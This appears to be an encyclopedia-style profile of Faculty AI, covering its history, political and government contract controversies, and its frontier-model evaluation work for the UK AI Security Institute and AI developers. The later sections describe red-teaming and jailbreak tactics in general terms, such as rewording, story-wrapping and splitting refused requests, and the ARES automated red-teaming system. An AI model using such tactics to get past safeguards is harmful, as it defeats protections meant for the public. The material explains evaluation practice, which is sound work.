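# Faculty AI: London data science firm turned frontier model evaluator

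## How Faculty began, earned its money and became part of Accenture

Faculty is an artificial intelligence company in London with about 400 staff. It builds forecasting and planning systems for businesses and public bodies, trains scientists for jobs outside universities, and tests advanced AI models for governments and the companies that make them. Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andrew Brookes founded it in 2014. The consultancy Accenture has owned it since March 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose Faculty to lead a team of external testers working inside Anthropic.

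The company that builds an AI model usually knows most about its dangers, but it also loses money if it delays or withholds the model. An outside tester can correct for this if it is good enough to find the problems and secure enough to report them. Whether Faculty meets these conditions depends a good deal on its history, because for most of its life it made its money from other work.

### What testing a model involves

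A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified in 2023 would not qualify now.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Testers typically choose a set of tasks in advance, run the model on each one (often several times, since its answers vary) and score the results against an answer key or human performance. For example, to evaluate a model on biological weapons, testers might ask it about failed laboratory procedures and compare its score with that of working biologists. Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones because the model may lack the skill, or the testers may have failed to draw it out, perhaps because they wrote poor instructions or left out a tool that a real user would have.

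Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or cause harm. If the model refuses a request, the red teamer rewords it, hides it in a story or splits it into parts that look innocent, and notes which attempts work. One success proves that a weakness exists, but even a week of failures doesn't rule one out, because a more patient attacker may still find it.

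Much of this effort targets a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Testers often want to try the same model with its safeguards on, to see how well they hold, and with them off, to see what someone could do after getting past them. The public cannot switch the safeguards off, so testing without them requires the developer's cooperation.

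A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models, is in an awkward position because it needs the developer for access and quite often for its fee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists evaluation, red teaming and safeguard testing among Faculty's tasks, along with alignment assessments, which test whether a model pursues the aims and follows the limits its developer intended. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

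### A course for scientists leaving academia

By Warner's account, the founders had none of this in mind in 2014. Warner had been a physics research fellow at Harvard, specialising in quantum sensing. Ma had a doctorate in physics and applied optics from University College London, and Brookes had led an engineering team at the investment manager BlackRock. In *Voices that Matter* (2026), an interview published by Phoenix Court, one of Faculty's investors, Warner says employers wanted experience that people with new doctorates could only get from a job. The company's first product gave them that experience through two months of training and commercial work.

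Companies House's *Company Overview for FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED (08873131)*, from the UK's official company register, dates the incorporation to 3 February 2014, under the name Advanced Skills Initiative Limited. The company soon traded as ASI Data Science. The overview names no founders, so the evidence that Brookes was the third comes from other sources. Donnelly (2017), in *39. ASI Data Science*, a profile in the small-business press, names Warner, Ma and Brookes, as does the company. All three were still directors in early 2026, according to Endole's *Faculty Science Limited*, a summary of the company's filings. The early team was larger than three. Warner remembers an investor slide with five people on it, which labelled Brookes "Terrific Guy" because he had no doctorate and labelled the other four with theirs.

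The course, known as the fellowship, took PhD graduates and postdoctoral researchers from quantitative subjects. A listing on the course-review site SwitchUp describes an eight-week programme that ran three times a year. According to a 2016 fellow writing there, companies met the fellows and presented projects in the first week. For the next six weeks, fellows divided their time between classes at ASI and a project at a company's office. In the last week, they presented their results to all the participating companies.

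Fellows paid nothing. Pascal Bugnion, who took part in the first round in 2014, wrote on SwitchUp that ASI covered the cost by charging companies a recruitment fee when they hired fellows. ASI therefore made money only when it admitted people employers wanted, which helps explain why it kept each round to 15 or 20 fellows.

The programme has kept its basic design. Faculty's *Fellowship* page for the spring 2025 round advertises two weeks of intensive teaching followed by a six-week placement at a host company. By then the programme also took people with master's degrees, and applicants had to pass a coding test and an interview. Faculty says in its marketing that host companies go on to hire over 95% of their fellows, but the three glowing reviews on SwitchUp are too few to test that figure.

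The fellowship had produced more than 120 alumni after its first eight rounds. Faculty now counts over 500, and it plans a first Australian round for January 2027. Several hundred alumni work in technical jobs elsewhere, some of them at the AI developer Google DeepMind.

### From placements to consulting and software

According to a company profile on the start-up site Maddyness, ASI's consulting business grew out of the placements. Companies that had hosted a fellow for a few weeks came back with larger problems, and ASI began to take on that work itself. Donnelly's 2017 profile lists easyJet, the BBC, Siemens and Tesco as clients and gives a total of more than 150 projects in three years. Faculty has since reported over 500 projects for more than 250 customers.

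In 2016 the company built SherlockML, a software product it later renamed Faculty Platform. Data scientists used it to develop machine learning models (programs that learn patterns from data) and put them into service. Another selling point was that it let clients see more of what a model was doing.

A later product, Frontier, is aimed at managers and is unrelated to frontier models. Accenture calls it "decision intelligence". According to ITPro's *Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption*, Frontier connects a company's data, AI models and business processes in a single system for making decisions. It can also simulate the effects of a choice and search for a better one. The drug company Novartis uses it to plan clinical trials.

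Faculty applied AI and left others to build large models. Warner told Phoenix Court that the founders "just really didn't want to go into research", because they preferred applying AI to inventing it. As an evaluator, Faculty has the advantage of having no competing product to protect, but it has not trained a frontier model itself, and it does business with the firms that have. The private equity firm Apax, one of Faculty's investors, says that Faculty became OpenAI's first global technical partner.

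### The 2019 change of name

The company dropped its original legal name on 4 February 2019 and is now Faculty Science Limited. Four days later Warner introduced the new brand in Faculty's *hello world* (2019), writing that the name refers to both human expertise and machine intelligence. The design consultancy Pentagram had helped choose the name. By February 2019 the firm had finished more than 300 projects. It had worked for government departments and for the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum.

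Warner's post said the company offered "a thriving research programme on AI Safety", some years before governments set up bodies to test frontier models. The post gives no details, and the phrase did not necessarily mean what it would now. In 2021 Apax praised the company for "robust, fair and explainable AI, with advanced data privacy", which suggests that Faculty's safety work in those years dealt largely with the ordinary models it built for clients. A sales forecast that treats some customers unfairly is a real problem, but a very different one from a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon.

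Faculty's published research output was modest too. On an undated page about its history, the company counts 13 papers in AI safety and machine learning combined, or roughly one a year over more than ten years. That is a respectable number for a consultancy, though small for a research group.

### Investors and accounts

The London venture capital firm LocalGlobe invested in Faculty in January 2016, when the team numbered about ten. Later that year, City AM's *AI firm ASI Data Science raises £1.5m investment* named LocalGlobe and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as backers of a £1.5 million round. According to a 2021 TechCrunch article reprinted by Faraday Partners, Tallinn also gave Faculty 350 units of the cryptocurrency ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020.

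The Apax Digital Fund led Faculty's largest investment round, worth £30 million, in May 2021. This brought the total raised to nearly £40 million, according to UKTN's *London AI startup Faculty picks £30M funding, eyes international expansion* (2021). Apax had been a client before it invested. Apax's *British artificial intelligence company Faculty raises £30m of growth funding* records that its partner Mark Beith joined the board. Existing investors at the time included Guardian Media Group Ventures, LocalGlobe and Tallinn.

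Growth followed. Beith says that revenue quadrupled in four years, which would put it at somewhere around £10 million at the time of the Apax round. Endole's summary of the filed accounts allows a closer look at the last two full years before the sale:

| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £32.4m | £41.7m |
| Employees | 306 | 372 |
| Cash in bank | £17.0m | £12.0m |
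| Net assets | £21.7m | £18.0m |

Sales rose 29% in the second of those years, but the company still lost £3.8 million before tax (BusinessCloud, 2026). It was paying for expansion partly out of its savings, and its cash fell by about £5 million in twelve months. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted a little over two years, so Faculty would eventually have needed profits, new investors or a buyer.

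Faculty's turnover figure combines consulting, software and model testing, so it doesn't show how much the testing earned. In 2020 Warner said the private sector made up about 80% of the business and government the rest.

### The sale to Accenture

Accenture had worked with Faculty since December 2023 as the preferred partner for installing Frontier at clients' offices. On 6 January 2026, Accenture announced that it would buy Faculty outright. Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) presented the purchase as part of Accenture's effort to recast itself as a leader in AI. Accenture had cut 11,000 jobs in three months of 2025, and its chief executive, Julie Sweet, had warned that more would go if staff did not retrain for AI.

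The companies did not disclose the price. The evidence for the usual figure of more than $1 billion (about £740 million) is thin. Consultancy.uk's *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026) traces it to a Financial Times report that two of Faculty's investors, Apax Digital and Mercuri, had said the deal made the company a "unicorn", a start-up worth over $1 billion. Apax's announcement (2026) repeated the word but noted that the terms were confidential. The figure is therefore the minimum implied by the word "unicorn", and it comes from sellers who had good reason to advertise a high price but were also in a position to know it. If they were right, Accenture paid at least 17 times Faculty's annual turnover for a business that was losing money. Presumably it was buying the staff and the prospects of Frontier more than the existing contracts.

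The sale completed on 16 March 2026. More than 400 people moved to Accenture, and Warner became its chief technology officer, as UKTN's *Faculty founder named Accenture CTO after acquisition* reported. Warner also joined Accenture's global management committee and, under the plan announced in January, was to stay on as head of Faculty.

Before the purchase, Faculty was a loss-making firm of 400 people and might have hesitated to offend a client whose fees it needed. As part of a company with around 800,000 employees, it can more easily afford to lose one. But the purchase also created a new worry about Faculty as an evaluator, because Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and gains when customers trust the models Faculty tests. Sweet's stated aim after the deal was to lead in AI's "safe, widespread adoption", and Faculty's head now also sets Accenture's technology strategy.

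## Work for Vote Leave and the UK government, and the complaints about it

Critics questioned Faculty's ties to powerful clients long before Accenture bought it. In 2016 the company worked for Vote Leave. Three years later, two of the campaign's strategists moved into the prime minister's office, and by then Faculty was winning government contracts. By the summer of 2020, journalists and campaign groups had found several conflicts of interest around Faculty, meaning financial or personal ties that could bias a judgement or appear to. The existence of these ties does not show that they won anyone a contract.

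### What ASI did for Vote Leave

Dominic Cummings ran Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum. He later wrote at length about the campaign and mentioned having "hired physicists", but would not say who they were. Invoices that Vote Leave had to lodge with the Electoral Commission, the UK's election regulator, strongly suggest that they came from ASI Data Science, as Faculty was then known. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr found that the invoices included payments to "Advanced Skills Institute", a variant of ASI's legal name. She reported this in the Observer in May 2017, in an article that survives as the European Press Prize's *The Great British Brexit Robbery* (2017).

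Vote Leave paid ASI £114,000 but declared only £71,000 of it, according to the Observer. Vote Leave was responsible for the undeclared £43,000 because the campaign, not its supplier, had to file the spending return. ASI was a small supplier. Vote Leave could spend £7 million and paid £3.9 million of that to AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that targeted adverts at chosen voters on social media. When the Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave more than £60,000 in 2018, its main finding concerned £675,000 that had gone to another campaign group and on to AggregateIQ, as Casalicchio reported in *Vote Leave hit with massive fine and police referral*. The payments to ASI were not part of that finding.

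It is harder to establish what ASI did for the money. Cadwalladr took the invoices as a sign that ASI had done the campaign's modelling, which in politics usually means estimating from data which voters a campaign might persuade. Marc Warner's brother Ben, also a physicist, had a central role in this work. The LSE, where Ben Warner now holds an appointment, calls him the architect of Vote Leave's data and marketing strategy. He was a data scientist at Faculty when Cummings recruited him to Downing Street, but it is unclear how much of his Vote Leave work ASI's invoices covered. Faculty has since said it gave up political work in 2019, according to the encyclopedia article *Faculty (company)*, which cites Wired.

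### The reported link to Cambridge Analytica

Cadwalladr's main subject was Cambridge Analytica, a political data company that had obtained information from the Facebook profiles of millions of people, most of whom had not consented. The Observer reported that data scientists had moved between ASI and Cambridge Analytica in both directions and that the companies had hosted events together. It also found videos of ASI data scientists presenting Cambridge Analytica's personality models. ASI told the newspaper that it had no formal relationship with Cambridge Analytica.

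ASI gave a fuller answer ten months later, in Faculty's *Cambridge Analytica* (2018). It said it had dealt only with Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, one of more than 110 organisations that took people from its fellowship. ASI trained and mentored these fellows during their six weeks at SCL, while SCL chose the projects and kept the data on its own systems. The last placement was in 2016. Middle East Eye also described regular work with SCL Elections through the fellowship.

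The fellowship would explain most of what the Observer found, including the movement of staff. A talk about a Cambridge Analytica model could have been a fellow's final presentation. The joint events fit less well with ASI's claim that it had never worked with either company "formally or informally" outside the placements.

Nobody showed that ASI had handled the Facebook data or passed any of it to Vote Leave. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began an investigation in 2017. In the ICO's 2020 letter to MPs, the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said she had found nothing to change her view that SCL and Cambridge Analytica took no part in the referendum campaign, according to City AM's *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules*. The companies had made only some initial inquiries, and the Facebook data covered American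 voters, as BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn’t Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says* reported. If Cambridge Analytica did not work on the referendum, ASI is very unlikely to have brought it into the campaign.

### A detector for Islamic State videos

In February 2018 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, announced a program it had developed with ASI to detect Islamic State propaganda videos. The program cost £600,000 in public money, according to Business Insider's *The UK government has developed AI so powerful it can block 99.99%*. The developers trained it on the sound and pictures of more than 1,000 of the group's videos. It had to distinguish propaganda from journalism about the same events, such as an Al Jazeera report on Islamic State.

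Large platforms already had their own detectors, so the Home Office meant this one for smaller sites. It had counted more than 400 platforms that the group's supporters used in 2017, including 145 that were new in the second half of the year. Most links to the propaganda spread within two hours of its release, so the Home Office wanted sites to scan each video during upload, before anyone could watch it.

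The Home Office reported in *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* that the program detected 94% of the propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy", meaning that only 50 of a million randomly selected videos would need a human check. Nearly all randomly selected videos are harmless, so the figure is best read as a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one harmless video flagged in every 20,000. Accuracy alone would mean little, because on a site where one upload in 10,000 is propaganda, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

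The more propaganda a site receives, the more it can trust a flag. Suppose a million uploads include *r* propaganda videos. The program catches 0.94*r* and also flags about 50 harmless videos, almost regardless of *r*. The share of flags that are correct is 0.94*r* / (0.94*r* + 50).

| Propaganda videos per million uploads | Caught | Missed | Harmless videos flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
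|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 9 | about 1 | about 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 94 | 6 | about 50 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 60 | about 50 | 95% |

Most flags are correct only when a site receives more than about 53 propaganda videos per million. Below that, the program can still be useful if a person checks each flag, because one reviewer can get through 60 videos fairly quickly. But if the program blocked videos automatically on a site with ten propaganda videos per million, about five in every six blocked uploads would be harmless. The same arithmetic applies to the filters on AI models, which also look for a few dangerous requests among many ordinary ones.

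The Home Office did not publish the size of its test, which matters because the error rate is so small that 100,000 harmless videos would produce only about five false alarms. A random sample would also contain few war reports, so a site with a lot of news footage might get more false alarms than the error rate implies. *Faculty (company)* cites a Wired article arguing that Islamic State could easily dodge the tool. It also cites a Financial Times report from April 2019 that no company had adopted the tool, although it was free, so the 94% figure still came only from the launch.

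### The AI review and the pandemic

Faculty next won a £250,000 contract to review where government departments could adopt AI, according to The New World's *AI firm hired by Vote Leave wins seven government contracts*. The 2018 Budget had announced the review. Faculty said in February 2019 that it would work with the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service to find the best opportunities for raising productivity and improving public services. The contract gave a company that sold AI a say in where the government should use it, which is a conflict of interest, though a common one in consulting.

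In February 2020 Faculty began supporting the AI Lab at NHSX, the health service's technology unit. Much of this work soon shifted to the pandemic. In March the NHS announced a COVID-19 data store that would bring scattered information about the epidemic into one place, with help from Faculty, Palantir, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Prospect's *Pandemic, panic and patient data* says the data included hospital occupancy, emergency department capacity and the length of COVID-19 patients' stays. The companies were to use this data to predict where hospitals would need beds and ventilators.

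Faculty's best-known product from this period was the Early Warning System, which forecast hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead. Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic* lists positive test numbers, calls to the NHS's 111 advice line, and Apple and Google data on people's movements as inputs. These are sensible inputs because people who catch the virus usually get tested or phone for advice before they are ill enough for hospital, and changes in movement can hint at later infections.

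The system produced daily forecasts for England, each region and individual hospitals. It also forecast the need for beds and life-saving equipment, according to techUK's *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study that Faculty wrote. If admissions were due to rise in two weeks, for example, a manager could free beds or ask for more ventilators beforehand. The system had more than 1,000 users across the NHS, and Faculty (2022) reported that it had won a healthcare analytics award jointly with NHS England that March.

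There is much less published evidence of its accuracy. Faculty says the system was "112%" better at predicting admissions than "a simpler model", but doesn't describe that model or say how it measured the difference. An error cannot shrink by more than 100%, so perhaps the simpler model's average error was 2.12 times as large. If so, Faculty cut the error by about 53%, and how good a result that is depends on how accurate the simpler model was. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* (Meakin, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) reports a fuller test of methods that did not include Faculty's system. It covers forecasts for individual hospital trusts in England and scores each method against a named baseline, which assumed that admissions would stay the same. Faculty's system may well have done better than these methods, but its single percentage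 isn't enough to compare them.

Privacy campaigners worried about what the NHS work let companies do with patient data. The government released the data store contracts in June 2020, hours before the news site openDemocracy was due to take it to court. According to openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech*, the original terms gave Faculty and other companies intellectual property rights and let them train models on NHS data and profit from them. Government lawyers said a later amendment had fixed this in Faculty's contract, but did not release the amendment. Two weeks later, openDemocracy's *Fresh concerns over privacy and profit in NHS COVID data deals* reported experts' warnings that patients might still be identifiable from the data and that the companies could still profit. According to *Faculty (company)*, Faculty responded that the project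 gave it no access to health data. That is hard to reconcile with forecasting hospital admissions, unless the company meant individual patients' records.

Faculty also supplied analysts to two ministries. It built tools for the business department to forecast how the pandemic would affect companies and to track closures. Faculty's *Supporting COVID-19 Response* (2020), a proposal to the housing ministry, offered a team equivalent to about four full-time staff to analyse written reports on how local areas were coping and sort social media posts by topic to find out what worried people. The privacy campaigner Silkie Carlo objected that Twitter users don't represent the public. The New European's *Firm linked to Dominic Cummings wins gov coronavirus contracts* reported the ministry's reply that Faculty had stripped out usernames when collecting the posts and had done good work at a fair price.

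### The 2020 complaints about conflicts of interest

Most of the complaints were about how Faculty got this work. Five of its pandemic contracts appear in notices on Contracts Finder (2020), the government's contract register, and in *Advanced Analytics Taskforce 2019* (2020) by Tussell, a company that tracks public spending.

| Buyer and work | Dates in 2020 | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHSX AI Lab, strategic support | February to August | £930,000 | Contracts Finder |
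| Business department, effects on companies | Notice of 31 March | up to £264,000 | Tussell |
| NHSX AI Lab, COVID-19 data team | April to September | £2,331,398 | Contracts Finder |
| Housing ministry, data scientists | April to July | £400,000 | Contracts Finder |
| Business department, further tools | June to July | £120,000 | Contracts Finder |

These come to about £4 million, although the health department replaced the notice for the largest contract in November and may have changed its value. Warner said that year that government made up only a fifth of Faculty's business. The total seems too high for that, since Faculty's turnover in 2021 was probably around £10 million. Warner may have meant a different period, and departments don't always spend the full value of a contract.

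Journalists at the time could see only part of this. In June 2020 Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data* reported at least nine contracts since 2018, worth £1.6 million or more. The health department did not publish notices for its two large contracts until September and November. By then one had ended and the other had only weeks left. The delay kept outsiders from asking about the contracts in time to affect them, though it doesn't prove that anyone was hiding favouritism.

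Critics also objected to direct awards, which are public contracts given to a supplier without an open competition. Privacy International said no other company could bid for the £400,000 housing job because the government had relaxed its usual rules to act faster. The government cited urgency, which was reasonable in April 2020. Faculty also had a place on G-Cloud, a list of suppliers that have agreed terms with the government in advance. Buyers can hold a small competition among the listed companies or buy directly from one, and the notices for Faculty's contracts do not show which method they used. Faculty said it had won all its government work through the proper processes and had "strong governance procedures" to guard against conflicts of interest.

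Faculty's link to Cummings, who by 2020 was Boris Johnson's chief adviser, drew the most attention. He had hired ASI for Vote Leave, and his private company, Dynamic Maps, had paid Faculty nearly £260,000 in 2018 and 2019, according to The Independent. The payments are good evidence of a close business relationship, but they do not show that Cummings helped choose Faculty for government work. In March 2020 he emailed a senior civil servant to demand immediate approval of a £580,000 contract for another company, Hanbury Strategy, which a former Vote Leave colleague had founded. If anyone complained, the official was to tell them that Cummings had "ordered it", as reported in Morning Star's *Cummings gets former Vote Leave colleague a £580K Covid contract*. The email makes suspicion about Faculty more reasonable because it shows that Cummings was willing to intervene in this way, but the critics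 produced no such email about Faculty.

Ben Warner's position raised a related concern. After working on the Conservatives' 2019 election campaign, he became the prime minister's chief adviser on digital and data, and he attended meetings of SAGE, the group of scientists advising the government on the pandemic. Marc Warner also attended, as an observer for NHSX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining*. He said his client, the NHS, had asked him to come. SAGE did not award contracts, but a supplier who attends its meetings can learn what the government will need next, and a brother in Downing Street might hear it even earlier.

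Two Conservative politicians had invested in Faculty. Lord Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister, held shares worth £90,000 while overseeing the Government Digital Service, which promotes technology in the public sector. John Nash, a former minister, had also invested. Agnew at first resisted calls to sell, then moved his shares into a blind trust, which someone else manages without consulting the owner. He still knew which shares he had put in and would profit if Faculty did well. His shareholding was the clearest conflict of interest, since he stood to gain from a company in the field his office promoted. The complaints did not show that he had influenced any contract award.

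A senior Faculty executive also sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, when the centre hired the company. According to *Faculty (company)*, the firm said the executive had stepped aside from the decision, which is the normal remedy for such a conflict.

The Guardian broke many of these stories even though its investment arm had put money into Faculty, as The Independent pointed out. In December 2020, the month after Cummings left Downing Street, the Home Office awarded Faculty a three-year data science contract worth £2 million, according to Contracts Finder. The award is evidence against the idea that Faculty depended on Cummings for its contracts, although by then the company could also cite two years of government projects in its bids.

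## How Faculty tests AI models for the UK government and AI companies

In September 2023, the UK government began paying Faculty to study the risks of frontier models. Earlier that year it had set up a team of researchers, the Frontier AI Taskforce, to examine these risks. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (also AISI) in 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests models itself and hires outside companies for some of the work.

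### The AISI contracts

Faculty won at least three contracts from the Taskforce and AISI. The details come from Contracts Finder and from Find a Tender, the government's register for larger contracts.

| Dates | Length | Value | Task | Award procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September to 3 November 2023 | 2 months | £487,325 | AI safety research for the Taskforce | Direct award |
| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | 3 months | £1,054,475 | Multimodal models, jailbreaking, biology data, spear-phishing | Direct award |
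| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Nearly 5 months | £298,630 | Survey of AI systems' safeguards | Purchase from a list of approved suppliers |

The Contracts Finder (2024) notice for the January 2024 contract gives Faculty's legal name and company number, as does a later Contracts Finder (2024) notice for the safeguards survey. In 2023, however, officials entered the supplier as "Faculty LTD" in Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* and left the name out of Contracts Finder (2023). But they justified the award by citing "a unique capability Faculty have", so Faculty almost certainly received it.

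The three contracts add up to £1.84 million. Faculty earned most of this in the year to March 2024, but even then the contracts made up less than 5% of its turnover, so it could have afforded to lose AISI as a customer.

DSIT published almost nothing about the 2023 research beyond its link to the government's AI Safety Summit, which closed the day before the contract ended. The January 2024 contract covered multimodal models, jailbreaking, spear-phishing and "bio data obfuscation", which DSIT did not explain. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and the "jailbreaking pipeline" in the notice was presumably software for testing this automatically. Spear-phishing is fraud through messages written for a particular victim, and a model could make it much cheaper.

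For the safeguards survey, AISI wanted a partner to map how attackers might get around the defences of selected closed-source systems, whose developers keep the underlying model private. Faculty shared the work with two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, according to the order form in Contracts Finder's *AISI Safeguard Survey Partner* (2024).

Faculty offers red teaming and risk assessments at £700 to £3,000 per person per day, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety*, a government catalogue entry on Digital Marketplace. At those rates, the £1,054,475 contract would pay for roughly 5 to 24 people working full time for three months.

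DSIT held no competition for that contract, saying the services "can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons" (Find a Tender, 2024). Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for 'content store'* reported that some people doubted this. That month, the department used the same sentence, with the supplier's name changed, for at least two American suppliers. The security firm Trail of Bits received £255,600 to evaluate guardrails (Find a Tender, *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation*, 2024), and FutureHouse received £235,084 for biology tests in which models use tools (Find a Tender, 2024). Each supplier had a different job, so all these claims could be true. But Faculty's job combined topics as different as fraud and biology, and it is hard to believe that no other company could have done any part of it.

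AISI later had plenty of suppliers to choose from. Deloitte beat two other bidders to a £950,000 chemistry and biology contract in February 2025, according to Find Tender's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). Five months later, 18 organisations bid for a contract worth up to £5 million, and Rethink Priorities UK won it, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). These bids don't prove that Faculty had rivals in 2023, when the field was younger. But AISI closed bidding for the safeguards survey a month before it chose the winner, so Faculty probably had to compete for that work too.

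### How an evaluation runs

DSIT did not publish Faculty's methods, but evaluations of dangerous capabilities tend to follow similar steps. AISI listed several of these steps when it advertised the work that Deloitte won. OpenAI (2024) gives more detail in the system card for its o1 model. A system card is a developer's public report on what a model can do, what risks it poses and how people tested it.

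Testers begin by choosing a threat specific enough to test. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague, and a more useful version would specify who the attacker is, what they already know and which part of their plan the model would make easier.

The testers then write tasks that stand in for that part of the plan. They need subject experts to do this, because someone without a biology background can't tell which laboratory problems slow people down or whether a plausible answer would work. AISI asked its chemistry and biology supplier to write questions and tasks, and rubrics listing what a good answer must contain.

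Next they run the model, ideally with and without its safeguards. OpenAI tests "pre-mitigation" versions of its models, which lack the safety training given to the public version. Outside red teamers had access to o1 at several stages of its safety training between October and early December 2024.

A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. When OpenAI tested o1 on puzzles from hacking competitions, it allowed 12 attempts at each, and o1 solved 46% of the puzzles at high-school level and 13% at both university and professional level. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Counting any success in 12 attempts is a fair test of what attackers could do if they can easily check which attempt worked, but it overstates what they could do if they can't.

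Experts can grade a few hundred answers by hand, but for larger tests evaluators often use software, and the way it scores answers affects the results. The security company Gray Swan invited people to try to break o1's safeguards. For violence and self-harm, an attempt counted as successful if OpenAI's own moderation filter gave the answer a high enough score. About 6% of attempts to get harmful text succeeded, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI said this was because o1 gave longer and more detailed answers once someone got past its refusals, and these were more often severe enough to count.

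Even with an older model as a baseline, test results can be hard to interpret. OpenAI also asked red teamers to compare answers from o1 and GPT-4o without knowing which was which. They rated o1 safer in 60% of the conversations that counted and GPT-4o safer in 28%. This seems to contradict Gray Swan's result, but Gray Swan measured how often attackers got through, not which of two answers was safer.

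Human performance is another common baseline. The research nonprofit METR found that o1 did about as well on a set of multi-step tasks as people who had two hours for each. METR didn't think this was the model's limit, because it estimated that around 70% of the failures were spurious, such as those caused by mistakes in using the tools. AISI also runs uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task when a model helps them. These resemble the real threat more closely than a question-and-answer test does, but they are slower and need many participants.

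The testers report to whoever hired them, and the public may see only part of the results. OpenAI's card includes findings from METR and from Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behaviour, but leaves out the tests that the UK and US safety institutes ran before release. The outside red teamers tested a nearly finished version of o1, and OpenAI decided that the later changes were too small to affect their findings.

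### What ARES automates

Red teaming by hand is slow. Thomas Clarke, who leads Faculty's AI safety and security work, writes in *Beyond manual red teaming* (2026) that experts sometimes have as little as ten hours to explore a whole area of misuse. He adds that two experts who start from the same question can reach very different results, which makes it hard to compare models.

Faculty's answer is ARES, the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System. Faculty built it with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, using money from a safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. An expert gives ARES a topic, and the system then works in a loop:

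1. A generator writes a batch of varied opening questions on the topic.
2. A simulator plays the part of a red teamer and holds a conversation with the model, starting from each question.
3. A rater scores every conversation on criteria such as accuracy, detail, willingness to help and the scale of possible harm, and cites passages to support its scores.
4. A coordinating program uses the scores to guide the next batch of questions, so that the search moves towards areas where the model gave riskier answers.

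The expert can sort the conversations by score, pick one and take over from any point.

Seven biologists from SecureBio tried ARES on two openly available Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each biologist used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, and Faculty varied the order so that practice would not favour either method. They completed a median of five conversations per session in the chat window, some as long as 50 messages, and produced hundreds with ARES.

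Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but Clarke reports a significant increase for both models only in willingness. That is limited evidence of danger, because a model can be willing to help and still give useless advice. Clarke doesn't report how large the increases were, and he warns that seven people is a small sample.

A larger search should also produce some increase. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 2% of conversations. Testers would see at least one such answer about 10% of the time if they ran five conversations, and about 98% of the time if they ran 200. This helps red teamers, who want to find rare failures. But if testers searched one model harder than another, they can't conclude that it is riskier.

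The biologists still preferred to work by hand when a line of questioning needed creativity or fine judgement, and they had mixed confidence in the automatic scores. Faculty hasn't yet shown that feeding high-scoring conversations back into the system improves the next questions, or that ARES works on models with strong safeguards. The second gap matters more for Faculty's business, because the companies that hire outside testers tend to have such models. For now, ARES is best used to give experts more material to judge.

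### Work for AI companies

Faculty also tests models for the companies that develop them. Clarke's profile describes him as helping "frontier labs safely deploy the latest models" and lists third-party evaluations of risks from child safety to biosecurity. It does not name the companies or give results.

A system card may not show who did which tests either. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". In that answer, published in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs only as examples, so Faculty could have tested its models too. Faculty's work could also reach a developer through AISI, and the developer might then credit only AISI.

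The contract notices and Clarke's article show what Faculty offered or agreed to do, but not what it found in a frontier model or whether a developer changed anything in response. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, as would a full set of biology questions with expert answers. But a developer can publish success rates and its own response without revealing the method, as OpenAI did with Gray Swan's results. Without such figures, the public can't judge how good Faculty's testing is, though its clients may be able to.

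### Drones, defence and the January 2025 criticism

While testing models for AISI, Faculty was also building up a defence business. It hired Andrew van der Lem, a former senior civil servant, in 2021 to start the work. Coulter (2025) reported in *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* that van der Lem's team had about 70 people by March 2025. In an early partnership with the UK's Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, Faculty tested AI on six projects. In one, it worked out how often satellites needed to send data to Earth, which saved a lot of bandwidth.

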